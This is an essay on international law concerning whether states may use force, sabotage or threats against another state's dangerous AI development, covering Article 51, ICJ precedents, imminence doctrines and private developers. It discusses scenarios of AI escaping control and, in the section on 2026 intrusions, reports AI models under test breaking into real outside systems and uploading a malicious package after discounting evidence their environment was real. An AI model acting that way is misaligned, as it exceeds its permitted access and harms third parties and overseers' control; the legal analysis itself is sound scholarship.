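# Self-defence against states developing dangerous AI: international law and the risk of preventive escalation

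## The question and the rules on force between states

Self-defence against dangerous AI development raises the question of whether international law allows one state to use force, sabotage or other pressure to stop another from building an artificial intelligence that the first regards as a grave threat. In the simplest case, state B is training a system that state A believes could disarm or destroy it. A can protest, stop selling B computer chips, break into B's computers to spoil the work, or bomb the building that houses them. Protests and export bans rarely raise legal difficulties, and lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion. The legal status of sabotage is less clear. Bombing falls under the ban on the use of force between states, the central rule of the modern law on war.

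The question reached a wide public in 2023, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in TIME magazine for an international moratorium on the largest training runs, the long computations, usually in large data centres, that produce AI models. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement broke the moratorium, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) quotes that line at its opening. MAIM stands for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the idea, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang put forward in 2025, that states will deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that invokes self-defence to let its members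 act against forbidden projects anywhere. *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, urged American policymakers to rehearse when and how they might intervene against a Chinese effort to build AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

Yudkowsky's proposal rests on his expectation that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks, will kill everyone if anyone builds it with anything like present methods. A national ban would then give little protection, since a system trained in Iceland would be as deadly to an American as one trained in Texas. In a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he proposes that states gather the specialised chips that train and run large models into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international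 supervision. If diplomacy failed, states would enforce these limits with conventional force. His example is North Korea, with around 50 nuclear bombs, stealing chips and building an unmonitored data centre. He says the great powers should tell Pyongyang to shut it down or face an attack on it, and should not let fear of nuclear retaliation hold them back.

Yudkowsky wants all this said in advance because states have blundered into war by misreading warnings. He cites one view that Hitler took Britain's diplomatic phrasing about Poland in 1939 for softness. He uses "lawful force" to mean force that comes from a short list of known sources under rules people can learn, so that anyone can avoid it by complying. He rejects private violence against AI companies, which he thinks would stop nothing. But force between states is not lawful just because it is predictable. A treaty binds only the states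 that join it, and Yudkowsky accepts that an alliance threatening non-members would be extraordinary. In his example, North Korea has signed nothing, so whether the United States and China could lawfully carry out their threat depends on rules that already bind all three.

### The ban on force and its two exceptions

The most important of those rules are in the United Nations Charter of 1945, a treaty that nearly every state has joined. Article 2(4) forbids members "the threat or use of force" against another state's territorial integrity or independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. Force here mainly means military action and acts with comparable effects. The usual reading excludes economic pressure, and Article 41 gives that reading some support because it lists the interruption of trade and of postal and radio links among measures "not involving the use of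 armed force".

In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, reasoned that a threat to use force is unlawful whenever the force itself would be. So if A may not bomb B's data centre, A may not threaten to bomb it to make B shut it down. Yudkowsky's message to Pyongyang falls under the same rule as the air strike, and so does any open policy of deterrence by bombing. Under Article 33 of the Charter, the parties to a dispute must first seek a solution by negotiation, mediation, arbitration or some other peaceful means of their choice.

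Self-defence is one exception to the ban. Article 51 preserves "the inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs". "Collective" means that allies may help the victim. Only the graver uses of force count as armed attacks, so a state can suffer an unlawful use of force that is too slight to entitle it to respond with force. A state that invokes the right must report its measures to the UN Security Council immediately, and the right lasts only until the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace.

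The other exception is action by the Council under Chapter VII of the Charter. Under Article 39 the Council may find a "threat to the peace", which can cover dangers well short of an attack. It may then impose sanctions under Article 41 or, if it considers those inadequate, take military action under Article 42. In principle, this power is easier to use against dangerous AI than self-defence is, because the Council need not wait for an armed attack and B cannot avoid enforcement by arguing that its research is a domestic matter. Article 2(7), which keeps the UN out of domestic affairs, makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII.

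The Security Council's voting rules are the obstacle to action. A substantive decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. A party to a dispute must abstain from decisions on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not from decisions under Chapter VII. China or the United States could therefore veto Chapter VII measures against its own AI project.

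### Finding the rule when no court has ruled

The Charter is a treaty, which binds states because they agreed to it. Customary law, which binds states without a signature, grows out of a general practice that states follow because they regard it as law. A lawyer who asserts a customary rule has to show both the practice and the belief. If a state bombs a reactor and calls this self-defence, the raid counts as practice, but if most other governments condemn it as unlawful, their reaction weighs against the rule the state claimed. The ICJ held in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that the ban on force exists in both treaty and customary law. Article 51 does not mention necessity or proportionality, but states and courts accept both as customary limits on self-defence.

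No international court has decided whether a state may attack another's AI project, and one may never do so, since the ICJ can hear a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. Article 38 of the Court's Statute lists the sources its judges would use: treaties, custom and general principles of law, with earlier judgments and the writings of scholars as aids. Lawyers advising A would use the same list. They would read "armed attack" in its ordinary meaning and in the light of the Charter's purpose, look at how governments reacted to the nearest precedents, such as raids on nuclear sites, and reason by analogy. This would give them an argument of greater or lesser strength. Article 2(4) prohibits force in general terms, so it applies to bombing a data centre even though no rule mentions data centres, and A must bring its strike within an exception.

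The rules described so far govern when a state may use force, and lawyers call them *jus ad bellum*. A separate body of law, *jus in bello* or international humanitarian law, governs how the parties fight once hostilities exist, and it applies equally to aggressor and victim. A strike must comply with both. Even if A may lawfully respond to an attack by B, it may not bomb a data centre that only stores hospital records. A raid that kills nobody and destroys only military computers is still unlawful if A had no right to use force.

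Lawyers also distinguish kinds of self-defence by timing. Anticipatory self-defence is force against an armed attack that is imminent but has not begun, for example when B has ordered the attack and its forces are moving. Preventive self-defence is force against a danger that may arise later. Many governments and scholars accept anticipatory self-defence in some form, though they disagree about how close an attack must be to count as imminent. Few accept preventive self-defence. Force against a training run seems at first to be preventive, since B is still developing the AI and has not yet used it.

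The literature uses these labels inconsistently. Grimal and Pollard (2023), who defend some uses of force against non-imminent threats, argue that if the defender had advanced AI, lawyers could re-categorise certain "pre-emptive" actions as "anticipatory". The draft treaty of 2025 likewise uses "pre-emptive" for action against the mere development of superintelligence. Under the accepted law, the test is how close the attack is, and renaming an action does not change that.

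### What a strike would hit

Developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, requires heavy physical infrastructure. CNAS (2025) describes the current path to breakthroughs as amassing specialised chips in massive data centres, which provide the computing power to train, improve and run models. These data centres also need cooling plant, fibre-optic links and a supply of electricity that can match a city's. They need technicians on site and a much smaller number of researchers, who may work on another continent. Yudkowsky points out that buyers want more training chips than Nvidia, the leading designer, has to sell, whereas land is plentiful and researchers and companies can be replaced. Plans to halt AI by treaty or by force therefore tend to target the chips and the buildings that house them.

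Training adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The finished model is essentially a file of those numbers. At two bytes each, 500 billion weights take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, so B can keep copies in another city or with an ally.

Unfinished models are also hard to destroy. MIRI notes that developers can restart a sabotaged run or return to the last good version, and that the hardware is distributed and varied and may belong to several organisations. Destroying one site would deprive B of chips and time, but B might still have the model. A late strike would still hinder B, which needs chips to run thousands of copies at once, but it would achieve less than an early one. A raid would achieve the most before there are any weights to copy, but it would also be harder to justify legally then, because A would have the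 least evidence that an attack on it is near.

Much of this industry is civilian and private. Companies lead the field, own or rent the data centres, employ the staff and sell the results to the public. The same building may hold a bank's payment system and a university's climate model next to the training run, so a bomb would harm people with no part in the training. The purpose of a run is also hard to identify, because frontier models improve broadly. MIRI observes that a model meant to excel at programming will probably be better at AI research as well, to a degree that its own developers cannot predict. A can learn the size of the building and its power lines from satellite pictures, but it has to rely on spies, intercepted messages or B's word to learn what the company is training there and why.

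### Three test cases

Arguments about striking AI projects often conflate legally distinct dangers. These can be separated into three cases, though a real project could fit more than one. For example, a military programme can also be careless, and a private company can work under government contract.

In the rival case, B builds AI that A expects B to use against it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario for how such a contest might start, in which the United States and China see that AI will soon transform their economies and armed forces, consolidate their AI companies and launch national projects. Suppose that B runs such a project under its defence ministry, and A's spies obtain a plan to have the next model design a cyberweapon that could disable A's nuclear arsenal. This case is the closest to ordinary self-defence because there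 is a hostile state and a conceivable attack. The doubt is about time and intention, since B is still acquiring the capability and nobody in its government has yet decided to use it.

In the reckless case, B has no hostile aim but builds AI that may escape its control and harm everyone, including B's own people. Here B's science ministry wants cures for cancer sooner, so it has set thousands of copies of a model to work on AI research around the clock, with each generation designing the next and far too few people checking the results. Hendrycks has named such a fleet as an example of a line that states should not let each other cross, and expects that it would need months to reach its goal. MIRI replies that it could plausibly move too fast for outsiders to notice and respond. A may face destruction, but no one is planning to attack it. This makes the reckless case the hardest of the three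 to fit to the words of Article 51, even though the harm could be the greatest.

In the private-developer case, a company on B's territory builds such AI, and B cannot or will not stop it. The company rents chips in three data centres, one of which belongs to a firm from A, and B's parliament has never given any regulator the power to halt a training run. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states must take precautions against threats from AI to the right to life, so B's inaction may itself be unlawful. That would give A a legal complaint against B but would not by itself give A a right to use force on B's soil, because Article 51 depends on an armed attack, not on illegality in general. If B's government consents by asking A to help shut the data centres down, A can act there within the terms of the request without breaking the ban on force.

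## Can building a dangerous AI be an armed attack?

The UN Charter does not define "armed attack". Lawyers take most of their understanding of the term from two ICJ judgments, one about rebels in Central America and the other about tankers in the Persian Gulf.

### What the Court counts as an armed attack

The United States had armed and trained the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. In the Nicaragua case, it argued that it was defending El Salvador against rebels supplied by Nicaragua. The ICJ rejected this argument in 1986 and distinguished armed attacks from lesser uses of force by their "scale and effects". Sending an armed band across a border is an armed attack if the same operation by regular troops would have been one rather than a mere frontier incident. Giving rebels weapons or logistical help is not an armed attack, though it may still be an unlawful use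 of force or an unlawful intervention.

Another passage of the judgment is more relevant to AI. The United States had argued that Nicaragua was arming itself excessively and that this proved its aggressive intent. The Court called this argument irrelevant, because international law limits a state's armaments only through rules the state has accepted, by treaty or otherwise. A military AI project is at most an armament, so unless B has accepted a limit on its training runs, A cannot use their size as proof of an attack.

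The ICJ's *Case concerning Oil Platforms* (2003) arose from American attacks on three Iranian offshore oil complexes during the Iran–Iraq war. In October 1987 a missile hit the Sea Isle City, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and injured six of its crew. The United States blamed Iran and destroyed a platform complex three days later. In April 1988, after a mine damaged an American warship, the United States attacked two more complexes.

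The ICJ (2003) required the United States to prove that it had been attacked, that Iran was responsible and that the attacks were grave enough to count as armed attacks. The Court did not have to decide whether Iran or Iraq had fired the missile, because the American case failed without proof that Iran had. It found the satellite pictures too unclear to establish that Iran had working launchers at the alleged site. It gave no weight to the testimony of a Kuwaiti officer who said ten years later that he had seen a missile pass overhead, because he had seen neither the launch nor the impact.

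The judges also remarked that a missile fired from so far away could not have been aimed at that particular ship, and that nothing showed Iran had laid its mines with the "specific intention of harming" American vessels. They then found that the incidents did not amount to an armed attack even when taken together. By considering them together, the Court implied that a series of small attacks might add up to an armed attack in another case, but it has never upheld a claim of self-defence on that basis. It did not rule out that the mining of a single warship could be enough. Scholars have criticised the reasoning, and *The Oil Platforms Case*, a study of the judgment, concludes that the Court treated the law of self-defence inadequately.

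### The argument that development is itself an attack

A government that wanted to strike before B finished its system could argue as follows:

1. B's AI will cause mass death or comparable destruction in A.
2. The harm is attributable to B, meaning that the law treats it as B's own act.
3. It is the kind of harm that Article 51 covers.
4. The attack has already begun.

Someone who lights a long fuse under a house has begun to attack it, even if the explosion is a month away. On this view, training an AI system likewise begins an attack if it makes catastrophe nearly certain, as Yudkowsky believes it would with superintelligence. The argument depends on all four premises, and A would have to prove the factual ones.

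The prediction of mass harm is hard to prove because the machine does not yet exist and experts disagree about it. In *Oil Platforms*, the International Court of Justice found satellite photographs of missile sites inconclusive, so it is unlikely to accept photographs of a data centre as proof of what the model inside will do. A could strengthen its case with stolen test results or B's internal warnings, but it would still be relying on a forecast, whereas the United States in *Oil Platforms* could point to a ship that had already been damaged.

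Killing people and destroying property clearly qualify as an armed attack if the harm is grave enough. *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (Buchan, 2026) gives the example of an AI-enabled cyberattack on air traffic control that makes aircraft crash. A growing number of states would also count some attacks that only disable computers or delete data, a threshold that belongs to the law on cyber operations. A few, including Norway, say that widespread economic damage may be enough. Buchan thinks this is too broad because the ban on force is fundamentally a ban on violence.

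The harm a state fears from a rival's advanced AI may not involve violence. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, examines the premise that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence. It defines this as either the fall of the Communist Party or the end of China as a great power. If state B's AI makes its economy grow so fast that state A becomes irrelevant, A has suffered a historic defeat without being attacked. If B instead uses the AI to disable A's nuclear forces, the operation against those forces is the armed attack.

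The claim that the attack has already begun is the weakest part of the argument. Buchan maintains that even sending troops into another country is not a use of force until they cause harm, though some scholars disagree, citing the UN's definition of aggression. He also reports that states do not treat planting software with attack capabilities inside a foreign network as force, however large the intrusion. If planting hostile code in A's networks is not force, training a model on B's own chips can hardly be an armed attack.

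In *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, Lubin (2025) argues that the rules on starting and conducting wars neglect peacetime preparation, when the developers of military AI make design choices that shape later fighting. This criticism presupposes that the present rules on force do not cover development.

In the rival case, building the AI is not an armed attack, because B's leaders would still have to decide to use it. A's remaining argument is that such use is imminent. The comparison to a lit fuse, which burns down without anyone's help, fits the reckless case better, because there a catastrophe could follow the training run without any further decision by B's government.

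### Intent and causation

Most scholars who have considered the matter think that a state breaches Article 2(4) only if it uses force intentionally. Buchan finds three versions of this view. The strictest requires that the state meant to hit the target it hit. The most common requires hostile intent towards the state that suffered, so a missile meant for one state that lands in another does not breach Article 2(4) as regards the second. The loosest requires only that the state meant to use force against someone, which excludes only accidents such as a missile launched by malfunction. The escape of a civilian research model from a laboratory would not breach Article 2(4) on any of the three versions, because the state it escaped from never meant to use force against anybody.

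Buchan rejects all three. Much of the debate concerns the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, when pilots relied on an outdated map. Defenders of the intent requirement point out that China did not expressly accuse the United States of breaching the ban on force. Buchan replies that in the Security Council's debate, China called the bombing a transgression of international law "[w]hether deliberate or not" and Russia called it a flagrant violation of the Charter. He also cites Iran's pleadings after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Iran argued that a mistaken identification would not have made the act any less unlawful.

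These episodes are weak evidence, because none of the governments in the Belgrade debate named Article 2(4). Buchan's view has better support in the statements governments have recently published on cyber operations. None of these statements requires intent or negligence for a breach, and Australia and New Zealand count effects that a state intended or could reasonably have expected. But the statements concern operations that a state chose to launch. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) describes the same gradual move away from intention and argues that AI will reinforce it, because an opaque system's behaviour is hard to explain by what a person intended.

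Buchan relies on causation to limit what counts as an armed attack. A state must be the factual cause of the harm, which usually means that the harm would not have happened without its conduct. It must also be the legal cause, which excludes consequences too remote to be fairly blamed on it. International courts have variously asked whether the harm was direct, proximate or reasonably foreseeable. Buchan prefers foreseeability, meaning that a reasonable state in the same position would have foreseen that the forcible effects would occur in the ordinary course of events.

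This differs from negligence, because B can be responsible even if it takes every reasonable precaution. In one of Buchan's examples, a state slips an AI cyberweapon into the isolated network of a nuclear plant and takes reasonable steps to keep it there. A technician accidentally releases it onto the internet, and it does damage in other countries. The state is responsible because an escape was foreseeable. A state is not responsible if its surveillance drone crashes in a freak storm after a forecast of good weather.

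Buchan concludes that a state should not deploy AI whose behaviour its makers cannot predict unless it is reasonably confident about what the AI will do. A state that deploys it anyway should answer for any forcible effects, because it could have foreseen the potential for them. This is more demanding than the test he starts from, which covers harm that would foreseeably follow in the ordinary course of events, not harm that a state merely cannot rule out. If B's own scientists put the chance of losing control at one in ten, B might escape responsibility under the original wording, but not under Buchan's rule for untested AI.

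Factual causation could also fail in a race between developers. If B and C each released a system that was sufficient on its own to cause the same disaster, each could argue that the harm would have happened anyway. Buchan acknowledges this weakness in the "but for" test. Some scholars would replace it with a test from national law, but he finds little sign that international courts have adopted that test.

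### Can an accident be an armed attack?

Buchan writes about the ban on force, but self-defence has a higher threshold. In *Artificial Intelligence and the "Armed Attack" Threshold in International Law*, published in the same volume of International Law Studies as Buchan's article (Volume 107, 2026), Katie Johnston argues that AI, even when fully autonomous, leaves that threshold largely unchanged. The definition of armed attack does not require fault or intention, so it makes no difference whether a human or a machine started the violence, or whether either was mistaken. The gravity of the attack still depends on its scale and effects, and the use of AI does not in itself make an incident graver.

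On Johnston's view, B could not excuse a devastating strike by blaming its software, but A could not call a minor incident an armed attack just because it involved an alarming new technology. The Court's remarks about aim in *Oil Platforms* count against her view, since the Court appeared to care whether anyone had meant to harm American ships. One can also read those remarks more narrowly, as part of asking whether the United States was the victim at all in a war between two other countries. The Court has not yet settled which reading is right.

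The reckless case also differs from the situations both scholars had in mind, in which a state uses AI in military or intelligence operations. B's science ministry wanted cures for cancer and never meant to send anything abroad. Buchan argues that armed force requires a weapon, and a runaway research model is not obviously one. After the Chernobyl reactor spread radioactive material across Europe in 1986, governments complained that Moscow had warned them too late, but they did not claim a right of self-defence. When India accidentally fired an unarmed missile into Pakistan in March 2022, Pakistan protested and demanded a joint inquiry. These precedents offer limited guidance, because bombing would not have stopped the fallout and the missile had already landed. If an escaped AI kept shutting down A's hospitals and power stations, A would face ongoing harm that it could try to stop.

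If such a system were doing damage on the scale of a military assault, and B were responsible for it, A would have a respectable argument that it was under armed attack even though B had intended nothing. Scholars who require hostile intent would reject that argument. A could also make it only once the AI was acting against A, or was about to. During training there is only a risk of an accident, perhaps a terrible one, and neither Buchan nor Johnston gives a reason to treat a risk as an attack. So in the reckless case too, development falls outside Article 51. This is a problem for A, because by the time it could claim self-defence, the AI may have copied itself elsewhere, and bombing B's data centre may then achieve little.

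### When the developer is a private company

The law of state responsibility treats the conduct of a state's organs, such as its army, ministries and intelligence agencies, as the state's own, even when they exceed their orders. A company's conduct is attributable to B if the company acts on B's instructions or under B's direction or control, or if B later adopts the conduct as its own. Having offices in B does not make the company an organ of B. In the Nicaragua case, the Court asked whether the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the contras committed abuses. It held that funding, training and arming the contras was not enough to establish such control.

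By that standard, a government contract or subsidised electricity would not make the escape of a company's model an act of B, but an order from B's defence ministry to run the dangerous experiment probably would. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) proposes that if a state ever fields fully autonomous weapons, they should be treated much like organs of that state. This would make it harder for B to deny responsibility for its own weapons, but it would not apply to a commercial model that B never fielded. B's failure to regulate the company, even if unlawful, would not turn the company's conduct into an attack by B either.

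A might argue instead that the company has committed the armed attack. Article 51 does not specify that the attacker must be a state, and many governments accepted that the United States could defend itself against al-Qaeda after September 2001. The ICJ has been more cautious. In its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, it described self-defence as a right against an armed attack by one state on another. In any event, A would be bombing the territory of B, a state that has not attacked anyone.

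Some governments respond to this difficulty with the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. As Terranova defines it in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, the doctrine permits a state to use force against a non-state group on another state's territory, without that other state's consent, when the group has carried out an armed attack and the other state is unwilling or unable to deal with the threat. She traces the reasoning through South Africa's raids into Zambia in 1980, Israel's attacks on the Palestine Liberation Organization in Lebanon in 1981, Turkey's operations in northern Iraq in the 1990s and the American raid that killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011.

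The largest recent test of the "unwilling or unable" doctrine was the campaign against Islamic State in Syria. In letters to the Security Council in 2014 and 2015, the United States, Canada, Turkey and Australia justified their strikes partly by arguing that Syria was unwilling or unable to stop the group. Germany and Belgium relied instead on Syria's loss of effective control over the territory the group held. Syria protested that these governments were distorting Article 51. At an informal Security Council meeting in 2021, Mexico and Brazil objected to the doctrine, and China said that force against a non-state group abroad needs the consent of the territorial state. Many other governments have taken no clear position. This divided record is a weak basis for a customary rule, and China's opposition matters particularly for AI.

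Terranova fears that AI would extend the doctrine further. Lawyers judge a state's ability partly by its resources and its record of acting against such groups, and very few countries could suppress an attack that used advanced AI. The doctrine could then permit force on the territory of almost any poor country, even one that had done nothing wrong. She proposes dropping the word "unable" for such attacks, so that only unwilling states would lose their protection. This would protect a government that tried and failed to shut a laboratory down, but not a rich one that refused to try, which is the more likely position of a country with a leading AI company.

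Even the broadest version of the doctrine requires an armed attack by the company, and B's refusal to halt a training run does not meet that requirement. When the developer is a private company, A therefore still faces the objection that development is not yet an attack. A must also either attribute the company's conduct to B or rely on a doctrine that several important states reject.

### The intrusions of 2026

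In 2026, AI models that companies were testing broke into real computer systems. Anthropic described four such incidents involving its Claude models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The models had been told during cybersecurity tests that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta confirmed a similar break-in, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and Google acknowledged that its Gemini model had entered outside companies' systems.

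Suppose that the owners of the systems were all in A and the developers all in B. No government intended the intrusions, but on Buchan's approach neither that nor the developers' ignorance that the tests were live would settle the matter. A's claim of self-defence would fail because the intrusions were too small in scale. A break-in at a company or a poisoned software package may be a crime and may cost a great deal to repair, but it does not resemble an assault by regular forces. Adding the incidents together would not help A much. They came from separate companies with no common plan, and a handful of intrusions without deaths or destruction is a weaker series than the one the Court found insufficient in *Oil Platforms*.

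Attribution would also fail if the companies were running their own tests without direction from B. But if one of B's intelligence agencies had run the same test on the same model, its conduct would be attributable to B even if the agency had broken B's internal rules. B would then be responsible for any breach of international law, although the intrusion would still be far too slight to be an armed attack.

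The incidents may matter most for foreseeability in later cases. Buchan wrote that, as far as he understood it, AI could not yet develop attack capabilities that its makers had not given it. The Claude models did not need to develop their own, since their testers had set them hacking tasks, but they pursued those tasks in systems nobody meant them to enter. Buchan would hold a state responsible if it redeployed a system after learning of a failure and the failure recurred. By the same reasoning, a government laboratory that connects a hacking model to the internet after 2026 will struggle to argue that a resulting break-in was unforeseeable.

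## Imminence: how early may a state act?

If building a dangerous AI is not itself an armed attack, A has to argue that one is imminent. Lawyers usually trace the meaning of "imminent" to a British raid on an American steamboat.

### The Caroline

In 1837 rebels against British rule in Canada held Navy Island, in the Niagara River, and drew men and supplies from the American shore. The steamer *Caroline* ferried some of them across. In late December about eighty men from the British side entered New York, seized the boat, set it on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls. In the diplomatic quarrel that followed, which Forcese traces in *Impasse*, the British claimed that the American authorities had been "unwilling or unable" to stop the rebels. They also produced a captured American's sworn statement that the boat was due to take more men to the island the next day.

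Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, replied in 1841 that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain accepted the test and insisted that the raid had met it. In 1946 the Nuremberg Tribunal applied Webster's words to Germany's claim that it had invaded Norway to forestall an Allied landing. According to Lubell (2014), in *The Problem of Imminence in an Uncertain World*, the Tribunal found that no landing was imminent and that Germany had at most wanted to prevent an Allied occupation at some future date.

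Webster's formula fits the *Caroline* incident badly. The ship was supplying a rebellion already under way, and under the ICJ's Nicaragua judgment, supplying rebels is not an armed attack. Webster also wrote at a time when states could lawfully go to war over many kinds of injury, so he was not describing an exception to a general ban on force. Taken literally, "no moment for deliberation" would rule out any operation that takes weeks to plan, including almost any raid on a data centre. Most of the later argument is about how far to relax those words.

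### Four positions on timing

On the strictest reading of Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state may not use force in self-defence until an armed attack occurs. The jurist Josef Kunz took this view in 1947, writing that an imminent attack does not suffice. The best argument for it is that other governments can check whether an attack has occurred but cannot easily check a prediction of one. The Charter leaves predicted dangers to the Security Council, and a state that acts on its own prediction is deciding for itself whether its use of force is justified.

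The Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein softens the rule by treating an attack as begun once the attacker embarks on an "apparently irreversible course of action", so that the defender can intercept it before the first bomb falls. Lubell doubts that this is a separate position. Missiles that nobody can recall are already an attack, but troops heading for a border can still turn back, so a state that strikes them is acting in anticipation, whatever it calls the strike.

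Supporters of anticipatory self-defence allow force against an attack that is about to be launched. Derek Bowett argued in 1958 that Article 51 did not take away the older customary right to meet an imminent danger. Lord Goldsmith, the British Attorney General, told the House of Lords in 2004 that successive British governments had held the same view, and that the right did not extend to more remote threats. The moral argument is that no government can be expected to wait until a devastating attack hits a city before it responds. Lubell finds that states and scholars generally require an imminent attack to be close in time and to be a specific attack that someone is preparing, which excludes general hostility or a growing arsenal. The ICJ has twice declined to say whether anticipatory self-defence is lawful, in the Nicaragua case and in a 2005 case between Congo and Uganda.

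A third group would measure imminence by the defender's remaining opportunities. Schmitt (2003), in *Preemptive Strategies in International Law*, argues that a narrow reading of Webster may have suited the nineteenth century, but that modern weapons can inflict a devastating blow almost instantly. On his "last window of opportunity" reading, a state may use force when waiting would leave it unable to defend itself meaningfully and the aggressor "has irrevocably committed itself to attack". Schmitt adds that the attack must be almost certain. The window may close long before the attack, for example when a terrorist group is about to go into hiding. On this reading, a weak state may also lawfully act sooner than a strong one because it runs out of options sooner.

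The Bethlehem Principles are a looser version, because they treat probability as one factor among several, while Schmitt requires near-certainty. Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published them in 2012 to guide self-defence against non-state groups. A government would judge whether an attack is imminent by weighing the nature and immediacy of the threat, its probability, any pattern of continuing attacks, the likely scale of harm, and the chance of a later opportunity to act with less harm to bystanders. It would not need to know exactly where or how the attack would come, provided it had a reasonable and objective basis for its conclusion. Britain adopted this list in 2017. Critics complained that Bethlehem had mistaken the legal opinions of powerful states for the practice of all states.

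Allhoff (2019), in *Self-Defense Without Imminence*, offers the best philosophical support for the last-window reading, although he writes mainly about criminal law. He would drop the imminence requirement because he sees no reason why an attack must also be imminent if force is necessary to stop it. Criminal lawyers illustrate the point with a prisoner whose captor will kill him in a week and who has one chance to overpower the captor today. Under an imminence rule, the prisoner would have to wait until he could no longer save himself.

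The fourth position is preventive self-defence, and its best-known statement is the United States' National Security Strategy of September 2002. The strategy, which Schmitt quotes, said that the United States must "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to rogue states and terrorists, and would act "even if uncertainty remains" about when and where the enemy would strike. The Bush administration reasoned that threats of retaliation do not deter terrorists who seek death, or rulers willing to gamble with their people's lives, and that such enemies can hide their weapons until they use them. It also argued that the risk of doing nothing grows with the threat. The strategy called this policy "preemption", but force against an attack whose time and place are unknown is preventive. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said that such cases would always be few and that the United States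 would have to exhaust other means first, including diplomacy.

Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, objected in *When is it right to fight?* that the state using force would remain "in effect, the sole judge" of whether the threat was real. The same objection applies to Schmitt's reading, but under that reading the state must at least identify an attack and an attacker who has committed to it.

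### What the United Nations made of the dispute

Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, responded to the American strategy in September 2003, telling the General Assembly that if states reserved a right to act alone, without waiting for the Security Council, they would challenge the principles on which peace had rested since 1945. He then appointed a High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, whose members included Evans. In his note to the United Nations' *Follow-up to the outcome of the Millennium Summit* (2004), which contained the panel's report, Annan recalled deep divisions among governments over when force was appropriate.

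The Panel accepted anticipatory self-defence. In the passage Lubell quotes, it said a threatened state may use force "as long as the threatened attack is imminent", no other means would deflect it and the action is proportionate. Its example of a threat that is not imminent was another state acquiring the capability to make nuclear weapons, allegedly with hostile intent. A military AI training run that produces a system B might later use against A resembles that example in every respect that mattered to the Panel.

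The Panel said states should take such threats to the Security Council. It warned that allowing one state to act preventively on its own authority would mean allowing all states to do so. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, reported that the Panel rejected any widening of Article 51 and wanted the Council to consider authorising force against urgent dangers that were not yet imminent, such as terrorists about to obtain weapons of mass destruction.

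Annan adopted the same division in March 2005. He wrote, in paragraphs that the Global Policy Forum reproduces, that Article 51 fully covers imminent threats, and that where threats are "not imminent but latent" the Charter gives the Security Council full authority to use force, "including preventively". He also asked the Council to adopt a resolution setting out principles for such decisions, according to the yearbook of the United Nations, but the Council never adopted one.

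Governments did not settle the matter either. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than a hundred mostly developing states, responded to the Panel in February 2005 that Article 51 is restrictive and that nobody should rewrite or reinterpret it. At its 2006 summit, it again called on the international community to uphold the Charter's principles. World leaders meeting in New York in September 2005 declared the Charter's provisions sufficient to address the full range of threats to peace, wording that supporters of every rival reading could accept.

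American critics, by contrast, thought the Panel's imminence requirement too strict. A commentary from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, argued that the gravity and probability of a threat influence governments far more than its imminence, and that no responsible policymaker who knew of a planned nuclear strike would wait until it was imminent. This is probably right about how governments behave, but it does not establish a legal rule. The example also assumes that the policymaker knows of a plan, which is the fact A would find hardest to prove about an AI project.

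The Panel's report therefore shows respectable support for anticipatory self-defence, but not agreement on it. The Non-Aligned Movement's opposition carries considerable weight in customary law because the movement includes most of the world's states. Preventive self-defence has much less support, since both the Panel and the Secretary-General rejected it for states acting alone.

### A training run that starts in January

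Suppose B's defence ministry starts a six-month training run in January. A's analysts estimate a 30 per cent chance that it will produce a system able to disable A's defences. A's agents could blow up the data centre's cooling plant, but only until April, when B will move the work to a site they cannot reach. Sabotage with explosives is plainly a use of force, so A needs an exception to the ban.

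On the strict reading, A may respond only once the system has struck, which cannot happen before July. A would then have to fight with whatever still worked after the strike. Dinstein's version would help A very little, because the irreversible step would be releasing the system, perhaps minutes before it reached A's networks.

Anticipatory self-defence would give A a right to act when B had the finished system and was preparing to attack with it. In April there is no such attack to stop. An army takes days or weeks to assemble, and others can see it happening, but B might only need to give an order to software that is already running. A could then have too little time to stop the attack once it became imminent.

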